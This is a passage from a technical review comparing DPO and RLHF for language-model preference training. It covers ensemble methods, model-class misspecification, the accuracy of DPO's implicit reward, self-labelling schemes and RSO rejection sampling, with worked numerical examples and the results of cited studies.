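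Their method, PEPO, splits the preference pairs into L subsets and trains a separate DPO-style policy on each, with a slightly altered loss that makes the learned reward gaps smaller. To generate a response, PEPO rescales the policies so that their probabilities for responses in the data are comparable, takes the lowest of the L values for each response, and normalises the result. Suppose two policies have reached (0.71, 0.24, 0.05) and (0.075, 0.025, 0.90), both minima of the DPO loss in the earlier example. After rescaling, they agree on y1 and y2, and the first policy has the lower value for y3, so the combination is (0.71, 0.24, 0.05). PEPO can only correct errors on which the policies disagree, so if they all give y3 too much probability, the combination does too.

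The guarantee covers the tabular case, with finitely many prompts and responses and no shared structure among them. The required number of pairs grows with the number of prompts and the square of the number of responses, so for text it is again astronomical. The theorem also requires more policies than anyone trains. With 1,000 prompts, 1,000 responses and a 5% chance of failure, its formula gives L = 84 policies. Barla and colleagues found that two or three were enough in practice, and that using more could hurt because each policy then had less data.

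Their experiments are more encouraging than the theorem's assumptions. They trained models on UltraFeedback and measured their win rates against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2.0. DPO's win rate rose for the first few passes through the data, then dropped, while PEPO's rose and levelled off. The DPO checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out pairs did not have the highest win rate. At its best, PEPO reached 76.1% with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, against 70.7% for χ²PO and 69.7% for DPO+SFT. With Mistral-7B, the figures were 87.2%, 82.8% and 72.4%.

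PEPO has to run several policies for every response, and it does not produce a single model that a developer could train further. No one has yet proved the same guarantee for policies with shared parameters when the source of the data is unknown, as it is for most developers who run DPO on a public dataset. Barla and colleagues call this the most important open question from their work.

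## Proofs about training without a separate reward model

The failures in the previous section come from responses missing from the preference data. Even if people compared every pair of responses many times, DPO and RLHF could still produce different policies, because no finite network can represent every reward function or every policy.

A network's model class is the set of functions it can represent. RLHF uses two model classes, one for reward functions and one for policies. DPO uses only a policy class, which also determines the implicit rewards that DPO can express.

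### When the two methods must agree

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) starts from an ideal case. Preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, the data are unlimited and training finds the exact optimum. The reward class contains the true reward, and the policy class contains the optimal policy π*. RLHF then learns the true reward and uses it to find π*. This policy also minimises the DPO loss, so DPO returns it too.

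The two methods can also produce the same policy when data is limited and the true reward is unknown. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, prove that this happens on any dataset if the reward class consists of exactly the implicit rewards that the policy class can express. Both methods then find the same reward, and reinforcement learning only converts it into a policy. The theorem assumes exact optimisation. With a reference policy, it also assumes that the policy class contains the best-fitting of all possible policies.

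Real training meets neither set of conditions exactly. *Unavoidable Learning Constraints Alter the Foundations of Direct Preference Optimization* argues that DPO's formula linking reward and policy no longer holds once training constrains the policy.

### Whether the optimal policy must favour the preferred response

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, claim that the equivalence needs a further condition. Write δ for log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x), which is positive when a policy makes the preferred response the more likely one. If Δr is the true reward gap, the formula for the optimal policy gives

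δ* = δ_ref + Δr/β

Suppose the reference policy gives the preferred response a probability of 0.001 and the rejected one 0.1, so δ_ref is −4.6. With Δr = 0.2 and β = 0.1, δ* is −2.6. The optimal policy still makes the rejected response 13.5 times as likely as the preferred one, because the KL penalty outweighs the small gain in reward.

According to Yang and colleagues, DPO and RLHF optimise equivalent objectives only if δ* is positive for every pair. Otherwise, they argue, RLHF stops at δ* while DPO keeps increasing δ without limit. They estimate that 45.5% of the pairs in a common dataset do not meet this condition for Llama-3-8B-Instruct with β = 0.1.

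The condition does not affect the derivation of DPO. Yang and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that substituting π* into the Bradley–Terry model is valid whatever the sign of δ*. Their proof also fails to show that DPO ends at a different policy. A reward gap of 0.2 means that people choose y_w 55% of the time and y_l 45% of the time. Averaged over both kinds of label, the DPO loss for this pair is 0.688 at the optimal policy and rises to 0.693 if the implicit reward gap doubles to 0.4. The proof uses only the labels that favour y_w, for which the loss falls from 0.598 to 0.513. The same calculation would also work if δ* were positive, so it cannot establish that the sign matters. Elsewhere, the appendix gives the same formula for DPO's optimum as for RLHF's.

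Many real datasets contain only one label per pair, so DPO can push δ up indefinitely. This happens whatever the sign of δ*, and an explicit reward model fitted to the same one-sided labels has no finite best reward gap either.

Yang and colleagues also describe a trap during training, in which δ has risen above δ_ref but is still negative. The loss has fallen and the gradient is weakening, but the policy still favours the rejected response. The effect is mild in the example above, where the gradient weight would fall only from 0.50 to 0.39 by the time δ reached zero. For a pair with δ_ref = −47, about one standard deviation in their data, it would fall to 0.009. DPO may well never reverse the order of such a pair, but RLHF's optimal policy usually would not either. Length probably explains part of the spread in δ_ref, because each extra token lowers a response's probability, so a negative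 δ_ref may only mean that the preferred response is longer.

Their remedy is Constrained Preference Optimization (not the Contrastive Preference Optimization from machine translation, which has the same abbreviation). It adds γ times the average δ to the RLHF objective, which rewards the policy directly for favouring preferred responses. In the resulting loss, the implicit reward gap must overcome a margin of

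γ [1/π_ref(y_w|x) + 1/π_ref(y_l|x)]

Whole responses have such small probabilities that this margin would be enormous, so a working version has to rescale the probabilities. The method also replaces the RLHF optimum with a different one instead of bringing DPO back to it. A stricter version enforces a minimum δ for every pair without a reward model, but Yang and colleagues have not tested it in experiments.

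On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the constrained method had a length-corrected win rate of 26.6% on AlpacaEval 2.0, against 25.1% for DPO. The gap was much larger when Yang and colleagues first spoiled the reference policy by training it to imitate rejected responses. DPO then scored between 15.5% and 17.2%, and the constrained method between 24.3% and 27.6%. A margin clearly helps when the reference policy is bad, but the sign of δ_ref doesn't seem to be the reason. In another test, with a newer AI judge, a version of DPO that replaced negative values of δ_ref with zero reached 23.9%, while the constrained method reached 34.0%.

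### One penalty for good and bad prompts

*Explicit Preference Optimization* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) proves a limit for a broad family of losses, including DPO, that depend on the policy only through its probability ratios to the reference policy for the two responses in each pair. Suppose the reference policy is already ideal on some prompts and poor on others. Under mild assumptions about the labelled responses, if minimising such a loss moves the policy closer to the ideal on the poor prompts, it also moves it away from the ideal on the good ones.

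Suppose two prompts each have two possible responses, and people prefer one of the responses 75% of the time. Hu and colleagues' ideal policy would match these preferences, giving the preferred response 75% of the time and the other 25%. The reference policy is at 50–50 on the first prompt and already at 75–25 on the second. With β = 1, DPO multiplies the odds of the preferred response by 3 on both prompts. This moves the first prompt to exactly 75–25 but the second to 90–10. A larger β would keep the second prompt closer to the ideal but leave the first short of it.

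RLHF with a perfect reward model would also arrive at 90–10, so leaving out the reward model does not cause this result. The optimum of the RLHF objective differs from the proportional policy, and a developer who always wants the most popular answer would see no damage.

Hu and colleagues also want the penalty coefficient to move the policy smoothly between the reference policy and the proportional one. In the example, weakening DPO's penalty moves the policy past a 75–25 split and towards always giving the preferred response, which removes all diversity.

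The paper that introduces EXPO concludes that an implicit reward is unnecessary. EXPO builds the properties that the final policy should have directly into the loss, with explicit terms for human preferences and for closeness to the reference policy. The loss depends on the true preference probabilities, which nobody can observe, but labelled pairs are enough to estimate its gradient without bias. In controlled tests with known preferences, DPO and related methods converged to degenerate policies and EXPO did not. EXPO also had higher win rates than the DPO-based methods on real preference data. Without the link to RLHF, however, the policy no longer provably maximises a reward function.

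### When a model class is too small

A model class is misspecified if it does not contain the function that training is meant to find. Shi and colleagues use an example with three responses to show how misspecification can favour either method.

Responses A and B have a true reward of 1, and C has 0. The reference policy gives each a probability of one third. C's features are halfway between those of A and B, and the policy's logits are weighted sums of features. Any change that makes A more likely relative to C therefore makes B less likely relative to C by the same factor, so no policy in this class can favour both A and B over C.

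The reward class contains the true reward, so RLHF learns it and then searches for the best available policy. With β = 0.1, that policy puts almost all its probability on A (or on B, which is equally good). DPO cannot reach either policy, because its loss is lowest at the uniform policy, where training began. People are indifferent between A and B, so favoring A fits that comparison worse. It also improves the fit for A against C only by worsening the fit for B against C.

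| Policy | A | B | C | RLHF objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, same as the reference policy | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.667 |
| RLHF, best policy in the class | over 0.999 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | 0.890 |
| Optimal policy, outside the class | 0.500 | 0.500 | under 0.001 | 0.959 |

DPO stays at the uniform policy whatever the value of β. If β is above 1/3, the uniform policy is also the best in the class, so the gap disappears. In this example, DPO therefore falls short only when the KL penalty is weak enough that a lopsided policy gains more in reward than it loses to the penalty.

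In the reverse case, the policy can be any distribution, but the reward must be a weighted sum of the same features. The best-fitting reward model gives all three responses the same score, so RLHF has no reward differences to optimise and stays at 0.667, while DPO finds the optimal policy and reaches 0.959.

| Model classes | Outcome with unlimited data and exact optimisation |
|---|---|
| Both contain the right answer | RLHF and DPO are equally good |
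| Only the policy class is too small | RLHF is at least as good as DPO, and sometimes better |
| Only the reward class is too small | DPO is at least as good as RLHF, and sometimes better |
| Both too small, and equivalent | RLHF and DPO are equal, but online DPO can beat both |
| Both too small, and one contains the other | Either method can win |

Some examples behind the last row are rather contrived. In one, the reward class contains a single function, which wrongly favours A over B. RLHF scores 0.729 to DPO's 0.667 because this error happens to move its policy away from the uniform one.

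Online DPO does not always help when the policy class is too small. Shi and colleagues computed a version of the example with rewards of 12, 12 and 0. Online DPO converged to the same inferior policy as offline DPO, even with a sampling scheme designed to bring its gradient close to that of the RLHF objective. When they raised A's reward to 24 and made the reward class equivalent to the policy class, online DPO with ordinary sampling beat both offline DPO and RLHF.

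A policy class that is too small also makes DPO sensitive to which pairs people compared. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show that DPO picks the implicit reward whose preference probabilities come closest to people's, with each pair weighted by how often it occurs. The weights make no difference if the class contains the true reward, but if it doesn't, they can determine which reward DPO picks.

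In their example, responses A, B and C have rewards of 1, 2 and 0, and the policy has a single parameter θ that gives them probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. Training starts at θ = 0, where all three are equally likely. With β = 1, RLHF with the true reward would set θ close to −1 and give B, the best response, a probability of about 67%. If nearly all the pairs compare A with C, DPO matches that one reward gap by setting θ = 1. B's probability falls to 9%, and the average reward drops from 1.00 to 0.85. If nearly all the pairs compare B with C, DPO sets θ = −2 and B's probability rises to 87%. In both cases, the labels are unlimited and follow the same true reward, and the reference policy covers every response.

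Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which adds auxiliary variables to the DPO loss. These variables let the fitted reward leave the set of rewards that the policy can express, in directions chosen so that the policy still moves towards the RLHF solution. In their tests on language models, AuxDPO consistently matched held-out human preferences better than DPO did.

### Which class is more likely to be too small

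Shi and colleagues argue that in language models the policy has the harder job. A reward model scores a finished response. A policy writes one token at a time, so its probability for the first token must already reflect how good the possible continuations are. For the optimal policy, the value of a partial response is

β log E[exp(r/β)]

where r is the reward of the finished response and the average runs over the reference policy's continuations.

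Suppose after a risky opening, the reference policy earns a reward of 2 in 10% of cases and 0 in the rest, while a safe opening always earns 1. With β = 1, the risky opening is worth 0.49 and the safe one 1. With β = 0.25, the risky opening is worth 1.43 and becomes the better choice. The policy's target therefore depends on β and on how the reference policy behaves, while the reward model's target is the same for both values of β.

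This makes policy misspecification more likely when the policy and the reward model are the same size. But developers often use a smaller reward model. Shi and colleagues mention a 6-billion-parameter reward model paired with a 175-billion-parameter policy, where the reward class could be the weaker one.

Experiments on the main cases used GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters, with an existing harmlessness model in place of the true reward. RLHF beat online DPO when RLHF used the true reward and the first half of the policy's layers were frozen. Online DPO beat RLHF when the whole policy was trainable but RLHF used a reward model with only its last block and output layer trainable. These results match the theory. Freezing layers shrinks a model class, but nobody can check whether the full network contained the optimal policy in the first place.

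### How many pairs each method needs

With limited data, a separate reward model can have an advantage even if the reward and policy classes both contain the right answer. Shi and colleagues construct a task with two-token responses, in which d features describe each token. The reward for the first token depends on only k of its features, with k much smaller than d. The policy's target for the first token also includes the value of the possible second tokens, which here depends on all d features. Learning the reward model therefore requires estimating k numbers, while DPO requires estimating d.

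If only k of the reward's d weights are non-zero, a reward model can exploit this by penalising non-zero weights. After training on n preference pairs, its average squared error on the reward gaps in the data is at most of order √(k log d / n). For DPO, no estimation method can guarantee an error below order d/n. With d = 10,000, k = 10 and n = 100,000, and ignoring constants, these bounds are about 0.03 for the reward model and 0.10 for DPO.

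The second expression shrinks faster as data accumulate, and the two are equal at about 1.1 million pairs. Beyond that point, the theorem no longer shows a difference between the methods. For the quality of the final policy, the bounds are of order (k log d / n)^(1/4) for RLHF and d/n for DPO. These are equal at about 48,000 pairs, again ignoring constants and data-dependent factors, so RLHF's proven advantage applies only when data are scarce.

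The result also depends on the reward being simpler than the policy's target. If the policy's target involved few features and the reward involved many, the same reasoning would favour DPO. Shi and colleagues believe that real rewards are often simple or sparse. This is plausible for something like harmlessness or a correct final answer, but the theorem assumes it rather than proving it.

### Whether a reward model can add information

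There is a general argument that a separate reward model should offer no benefit. The preference pairs remain the only source of human judgements, since nobody labels the responses that the policy samples later. By the data processing inequality, a basic result in information theory, no computation on these pairs can add to the information they contain about people's preferences. Training a reward model is one such computation, and it can lose some of that information.

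Swamy and colleagues accept this argument and ask why two-stage training still does better in many comparisons. They consider several explanations, including better regularisation towards the reference policy, a computational benefit from on-policy sampling, and reward models that can learn from a wider range of data. They find evidence that none of these fully explains the advantage, although they cannot rule out that each contributes.

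The explanation they favour is a gap between generation and verification. Checking a completed sudoku is much easier than solving one, and the same may be true of many tasks. The preference pairs might then be enough to learn how to recognise a good response but not to learn directly how to write one. RLHF learns a reward model from the pairs, then uses computation, not more data, to find a policy that scores well on it. In effect it considers only policies that are optimal for some fairly simple reward, whereas DPO searches the whole policy class.

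Swamy and colleagues' equivalence theorem assumes exact optimisation, so a separate reward model may still help in practice, even though it usually shares the policy's architecture and even its starting weights. They suggest that a simple reward is easier to learn from the data than a complicated policy, even when the same network could represent both. They support this hypothesis with experiments, not a proof. In Shi and colleagues' two-token task, the advantage of a separate reward model follows mathematically.

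The information argument also applies only when the reward model has seen exactly the same pairs as DPO. A reward model trained on additional comparisons adds information, as does a program that checks answers or a person who labels new responses. The favoured explanation can be tested even without these sources. If it is right, RLHF's advantage should shrink on tasks where a good response is as hard to recognise as to write, and an explicit reward model should rank new responses more accurately than the implicit reward of a DPO policy trained on the same pairs.

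## Tests of the reward implied by a DPO model

Whether an explicit reward model really ranks new responses more accurately is easy to test, because any DPO policy can double as a judge.

To compare two responses, a researcher adds up the log-probabilities of each response's tokens under the DPO policy and under the reference policy. The response whose log-probability rose more during training has the higher implicit reward. For example, if two responses have log-probabilities of −210 and −180 under the DPO policy, and −220 and −185 under the reference policy, the rises are 10 and 5. The first response therefore has the higher implicit reward, even though the second is far more probable under both models. The ranking depends on the reference policy but not on β or Z(x). When the reference policy is unavailable, *Reward Auditor* (2025) sets its probabilities to 1, which leaves only the DPO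 policy's log-probabilities and would rank the second response higher in this example.

A judge's accuracy is the share of labelled pairs in which it scores the preferred response higher. Random guessing gives 50%. Accuracy matters most to a developer who wants to label new pairs without training another model, because the implicit reward is then the only score available.

### Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data

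Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared DPO's implicit reward with an explicit reward model trained on the same data. They started from Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B, trained on each of three preference datasets in turn, and tested on held-out pairs from the training dataset and on pairs from five other datasets. The two did about equally well on the held-out pairs, where the explicit reward model was ahead in 52% of the experiments, but it was ahead in more than 90% of the experiments on other datasets. Across five settings with unfamiliar data, they report that the implicit reward's accuracy dropped by 3% on average and by 7% at most.

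A different dataset changes both the prompts and the responses, so they also varied each separately with Gemma-2B. In one test, judges trained on summaries of Reddit posts ranked summaries of news articles. In the other, the prompts still came from UltraFeedback, but Llama 3 models generated new responses and GPT-4 labelled them. The implicit reward was less accurate in both tests. The second test is closer to what happens when a developer labels new pairs, because a policy's responses also move away from the original data during training.

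These results establish a modest gap but not its cause. To find it, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared explicit and implicit reward models that differ only in how they compute the score. Both start from the same language model and train on the same pairs with the same Bradley–Terry loss. The language model turns the prompt and response into a hidden representation, a long list of numbers that encodes much of the text's meaning. The explicit model's score is a weighted sum of these numbers. The implicit model's score depends on the probability the language model gives to each token of the response in turn.

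### Whether a judge must be able to write

One explanation for the gap is that a DPO policy must learn to write good responses as well as recognise them, which is harder, as Swamy and colleagues point out. *Empirical Studies on the Limitations of Direct Preference Optimization* gives this explanation and adds that fitting the DPO objective well requires a larger model.

Razin and colleagues prove that a model can learn to judge responses accurately without learning to generate correct ones. Its implicit reward can score every correct response at least δ above every incorrect one even if the policy's total probability of giving a correct response is at most exp(δ/β) times the reference policy's. With δ = 0.5 and β = 0.1, that factor is about 148. If the reference policy answers correctly once in a billion attempts, the trained policy could judge perfectly and still answer correctly only about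 once in 7 million. This is possible because the implicit reward measures change relative to the reference policy, so correct responses only have to gain proportionally more probability than incorrect ones.

They confirmed this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but no efficient method for finding one is known. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on pairs of valid and invalid routes, and its implicit reward ranked 99.3% of the test pairs correctly, compared with 98.0% for the explicit reward model. But the model with the implicit reward could not generate a valid route for any network in the training or test data.

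This experiment shows that a policy can rank answers very accurately even when it cannot generate them. It does not refute Swamy and colleagues' account of why RLHF often produces better policies. Razin and colleagues acknowledge that a gap between judging and generating answers could still affect response quality, even if it doesn't explain the difference in ranking accuracy.

### Meaning and wording

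Razin and colleagues' own explanation starts from what one training step does to the score of a response outside the data. They assume that the hidden representations stay fixed and only the last layer learns. For an explicit reward model, a step on the pair (y_w, y_l) then changes the score of another response y in proportion to

h(y) · [h(y_w) − h(y_l)]

where h is the hidden representation of a response with its prompt and the first dot is a dot product, which is larger when two representations point in similar directions. The wording of y matters only through its representation. If a paraphrase of the preferred response has a similar representation, its score rises too.

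Training changes the implicit reward of a response y by a sum over pairs of tokens, one from y and one from a training response. The sign of each term depends on the two tokens. A token that y shares with the preferred response tends to raise y's reward. A different token that would fit in the same place can lower it, because raising the probability of one leaves less for the other. Training a policy to prefer "Yes, I agree" can therefore reduce the implicit reward of "Sure, that's right".

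Suppose a policy gives one-token answers, choosing Yes, No, Sure or Nope with probabilities of 40%, 20%, 30% and 10%, and the only preference pair favours Yes over No. If training adds 1 to the logit of Yes and subtracts 1 from that of No, Sure falls to 19% and Nope to 6%. Both shrink by the same factor, so their implicit rewards are equal and the policy has learned nothing about which is better. Razin and colleagues prove that, with one-token responses and fixed representations, the implicit reward's accuracy on unseen tokens stays at 50% however long training continues. An explicit reward model can rank the same tokens correctly if their representations reflect their meaning.

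The proof does not directly cover real models, which update their representations and write longer responses, but the experiments do. In the simplest experiment, prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and the preferred responses all expressed agreement. Four small language models learned to rank the original responses perfectly with either explicit or implicit rewards. On paraphrases, the explicit reward models were still 100% accurate, while the implicit rewards were right only about 2% of the time, which means they ranked almost all the paraphrases backwards.

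The effect is smaller with ordinary preference data. Razin and colleagues trained six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, first on the general chat data in UltraFeedback and then on RewardMATH, a set of mathematics problems. The table gives average accuracy.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Held-out pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
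| UltraFeedback | Held-out pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Held-out pairs | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

On the second mathematics benchmark, which has similar problems but differently worded solutions, the implicit reward did little better than guessing. But after training on chat, it was 10 points more accurate than the explicit reward model on mathematics and code. Sensitivity to wording does not explain that advantage, and Razin and colleagues leave its cause to future work. They did rule out two other explanations for the implicit reward's weakness. It still trailed the explicit reward model when that model used the representations of all the tokens in a response, and when they left the reference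 policy out of the implicit reward.

The 11-point gap on held-out chat data also conflicts with the result of Lin and colleagues, who found no difference on familiar data. Razin and colleagues attribute their gap to new test responses worded differently from the training responses, but that difference should have affected both studies. Training settings may explain some of the disagreement. Lin and colleagues trained the DPO model for two passes through the data and the explicit reward model for one, at different learning rates.

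### Results for released models

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested judges on 1,097 sets of four responses to the same request. The responses differ in style, and each is paired with a prompt that only it suits. For instance, one prompt calls for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, and another for an explanation for teenagers at a safety workshop.

Tülu 3 8B DPO, an open model based on Llama 3.1, ranked 55.4% of the pairs correctly. Skywork-Reward-V2, a dedicated reward model also based on Llama 3.1 8B, ranked 68.0% correctly. At picking the best of four responses, where guessing gives 25%, the DPO model scored 31.1% and Skywork-Reward-V2 scored 46.6%. The two models were trained on different data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the implicit reward. Tülu 3's own 8-billion-parameter reward model, a closer match for the DPO model, ranked 62.7% of the pairs correctly,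 which narrows the gap from 12.6 points to 7.3. These two share a base model but may not have been trained on the same preference data.

The DPO models did better on consistency. Zhou and Li wrote three versions of each prompt and checked whether a judge ranked the four responses in the same order for all three. The two DPO models did so in 58.8% and 55.9% of cases, compared with 58.0% for the most accurate reward model. This is compatible with Razin and colleagues' explanation, which concerns the wording of responses, not prompts.

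### Judging the policy's own responses

A developer who uses the implicit reward to label new pairs needs it to be accurate on responses the policy wrote. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, found that it can do well on such responses. On 500 pairs of responses from Zephyr-β, the model's implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o 69.8% of the time, compared with 62.4% for an explicit reward model with the same starting point and training data, and 65.6% for one trained on 555,000 pairs.

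The choice of pairs probably favoured the implicit reward. Chen and colleagues took them from a dataset they had built by sampling 16 responses to each prompt and keeping the two with the highest and lowest implicit rewards, adjusted for length. The gap in implicit reward is therefore unusually large in these pairs, and they did not select pairs in the same way for the explicit reward models.

*Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, Zhou and Cai, 2026) found the opposite in a more controlled test. A gold reward model, which stood in for true human preference, labelled Anthropic's dialogue data. The explicit reward model and the DPO model then started from the same Pythia model and were trained with the same settings. The explicit reward model was more accurate at identifying the best and worst responses in a set of generated candidates,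 at every set size from 2 to 16. However, the gold model was itself an explicit reward model, so it may have been easier for another explicit reward model to imitate.

Zhang and colleagues also trained the implicit reward and the explicit reward model on randomly flipped labels. The implicit reward memorised all the labels, while the explicit reward model's accuracy stayed at chance. They suggest that the implicit reward is more flexible because it uses the language model's whole output layer, which has a set of weights for every token in the vocabulary, while the explicit reward model has only one set. This flexibility may make it easier for the implicit reward to fit accidental features of the training pairs.

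### Training on the implicit reward

Optimising a policy's own implicit reward with the same reference policy and the same β gives back the same policy, as a lemma in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) confirms. This is a reason to doubt that a policy can improve by labelling its own responses.

Self-labelling methods therefore have to change something else, and many make the latest policy π₁ the new reference policy. The next optimum is then proportional to π₁²/π_ref, which is what the same reward would have produced with the original reference policy and half the β. In effect, the policy moves further in the same direction, whether or not that direction is right.

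In practice this can help considerably. Chen and colleagues' method, DICE, pairs the responses with the highest and lowest implicit rewards and trains on these pairs, mixed with some of the original preference data. After two rounds, the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 12.7% to 20.7% for Zephyr-β and from 18.2% to 27.6% for a Llama 3 8B model already trained with DPO. Two rounds on the original data alone instead lowered Zephyr-β to 5.0% and raised the Llama model only to 21.0%.

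Much of the gain depended on correcting the implicit reward for length. Without the correction, the responses chosen as winners were on average 1,031 characters longer than the losers. Chen and colleagues subtracted a length penalty, which they tuned until the average difference almost vanished. In the first round with Zephyr-β, self-labelled pairs alone gave a win rate of 13.3% without the penalty and 18.9% with it. They saw no further improvement after three rounds.

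*SeRA* (Ko, Dingliwal and colleagues, 2024) used the implicit reward to label new pairs and to discard original pairs with small reward gaps. It averaged implicit rewards from successive rounds to keep the policy from reinforcing its own errors. With a 1.1-billion-parameter model, SeRA's win rate against the SFT model on an Alpaca benchmark was 74.2%, compared with 64.5% for iterative DPO. With Mistral-7B, SeRA's win rate was 86.9%, slightly below iterative DPO's 89.0%, but it rose to 92.7% when Ko and colleagues used more self-labelled pairs.

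*Ultra-DPO* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses the implicit reward during DPO training. It combines the DPO loss on human preference pairs with reinforcement learning on the policy's own samples, scored by the current implicit reward. The reward and the KL penalty on the samples have separate coefficients, β₁ and β₂. If they are equal, the self-labelling term disappears from the gradient, as the lemma would suggest. If β₂ is smaller than β₁, training amplifies the changes that DPO has made. Lowering β₂ helped up to a point, but as it approached zero the policy moved far from the reference and its win rate fell.

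On Anthropic's dialogue data, Ultra-DPO gave Qwen2.5-7B a win rate of 87.8% against the SFT model, compared with 84.3% for DPO and 81.7% for online DPO with an explicit reward model. It also beat PPO and GRPO. But Ultra-DPO keeps training on human preferences, while online DPO, PPO and GRPO train only on the reward model's scores, so the result does not show that the implicit reward gives better labels. Accuracy on held-out pairs does not settle the question either, because in He and colleagues' ordinary DPO run it kept rising after the win rate had started to fall.

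Lin and colleagues made the more direct comparison by running iterative DPO twice from the same Gemma-2B policy, changing only the source of the labels. The policy's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval started at 10.1%. After two rounds, it was 11.1% with labels from the implicit reward and 13.9% with labels from an explicit reward model trained on the same original pairs. The implicit reward thus produced a little over a quarter of the explicit model's improvement, though the policy was small and the labels lacked the kind of length penalty that was decisive in DICE.

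## Experiments that draw pairs from an estimated optimal policy

In the experiment by Lin and colleagues, the reward model only labelled pairs that the policy had already written. A reward model can also help choose which responses to label, as Liu, Zhao and colleagues proposed in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*. They called their method Statistical Rejection Sampling Optimization (RSO).

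Liu and colleagues treat preference training as estimating an unknown distribution, the optimal policy π*. Statisticians usually estimate a distribution from samples of it, so they argue that the preference pairs should ideally come from π*, whereas DPO's pairs come from other policies. They add that DPO would not strictly be maximum likelihood estimation even if people labelled pairs from the SFT model, because those pairs would not come from π* either. Sampling from π* requires some idea of which responses it favours, and their method, RSO, gets this from an explicit reward model.

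### Bias or efficiency

The argument is too strong if it means that pairs from other sources lead DPO to the wrong answer. The probability of a labelled pair is the probability of drawing the two responses multiplied by the probability of the label given those responses. Only the second factor depends on the policy that DPO is fitting, so maximising the likelihood means making the labels as probable as possible. The DPO loss does this wherever the pairs came from. Liu and colleagues themselves note that the preference formula does not depend on how the responses were drawn.

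The source of the pairs can still bias the result in two situations. First, if some responses never appear in the pairs, the loss doesn't determine their probabilities. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) proves this again in a general form. Second, if the policy class is too small, the frequency of each pair affects which policy DPO produces, as Gopalan and colleagues showed. Otherwise the source affects only how many labels and training steps DPO needs.

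The three-response example from the derivation of DPO shows roughly how large this effect is. The reference probabilities were 50%, 30% and 20%, the rewards were 0, 1 and 2, and the optimal probabilities at β = 0.5 were about 4%, 16% and 80%. Standard large-sample theory gives the average distance from the best possible RLHF objective after 1,000 labels, counting only labels on pairs of different responses.

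| Source of the two responses | Average shortfall |
|---|---|
| Both from the reference policy | 0.0026 |
| Both from π* | 0.0022 |
| One from each | 0.0020 |

Pairs from π* require about 15% fewer labels than pairs from the reference policy, but mixed pairs require even fewer. In practice, sampling from π* would also waste many draws here, because two thirds of the pairs would contain the same response twice.

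A lemma in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization* (Shi, Zhou and Du, 2024) helps explain why mixed pairs do well. A policy's shortfall is at most its average error in the reward gap between two responses, one drawn from π* and the other from the policy. An error therefore adds most to this bound when π* often gives one of the responses and the current policy often gives the other. Shi, Zhou and Du offer this as another reason to sample near π*, although RSO draws both responses from its estimate of π*.

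### How RSO selects responses

RSO has six steps:

1. Train a reward model on the human preference pairs. It reads a prompt with two responses and estimates the probability that the first is better.
2. Sample 64 responses to each prompt from the SFT model. The score r of each response is the log-odds that it beats a randomly chosen SFT response, so a 73% chance of winning gives a score of 1.
3. Find r_max, the highest score among the remaining candidates, and keep each candidate with probability exp((r − r_max)/β).
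4. Set the kept candidates aside and repeat step 3 with the rest until eight have been kept.
5. Divide the eight into four pairs and let the reward model choose the winner of each.
6. Train the policy on these pairs with the DPO loss.

Step 3 is statistical rejection sampling, which turns draws from one distribution into draws from another by discarding some of them. By the formula for the optimal policy, π* gives a response π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) = exp(r/β) / Z(x) times as often as the SFT model does. The method keeps each draw with a probability equal to this ratio divided by the largest ratio, which cancels the intractable Z(x).

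Suppose four candidates have rewards of 2, 1.5, 1 and 0. In the first pass, the probabilities of keeping them are:

| Reward | β = 5 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0.90 | 0.37 | under 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.14 | under 0.001 |
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.02 | under 0.001 |

With β = 5, the kept responses are almost an ordinary sample from the SFT model. As β approaches 0, each pass keeps only the best remaining candidate, and RSO becomes best-of-N selection, which takes the highest-scoring responses out of N. Many RLHF papers also call best-of-N selection "rejection sampling". Liu and colleagues warn that this method relies completely on the reward model, so they recommend a small β only when the reward model is accurate.

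The procedure samples exactly from the reward model's optimal policy only as the number of candidates goes to infinity. With 64 candidates, a response that the SFT model gives once in 1,000 attempts has a 6% chance of being among them. RSO can only select from what the SFT model already produces, so it doesn't solve the exploration problem that Xie and colleagues described.

The best settings in the experiments also departed from the theory. DPO's loss has its own coefficient, which Liu and colleagues call γ and which equals β in the derivation of DPO. They got the highest win rate, according to their own reward model, with β = 0.5 for selecting responses and γ = 0.05 in the loss. Setting both coefficients to 0.5 or both to 0.05 gave worse results. The most successful version of RSO therefore drew its pairs from a policy proportional to π_ref exp(2r), which is much closer to π_ref than the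 loss's target policy, proportional to π_ref exp(20r).

### The 2023 results

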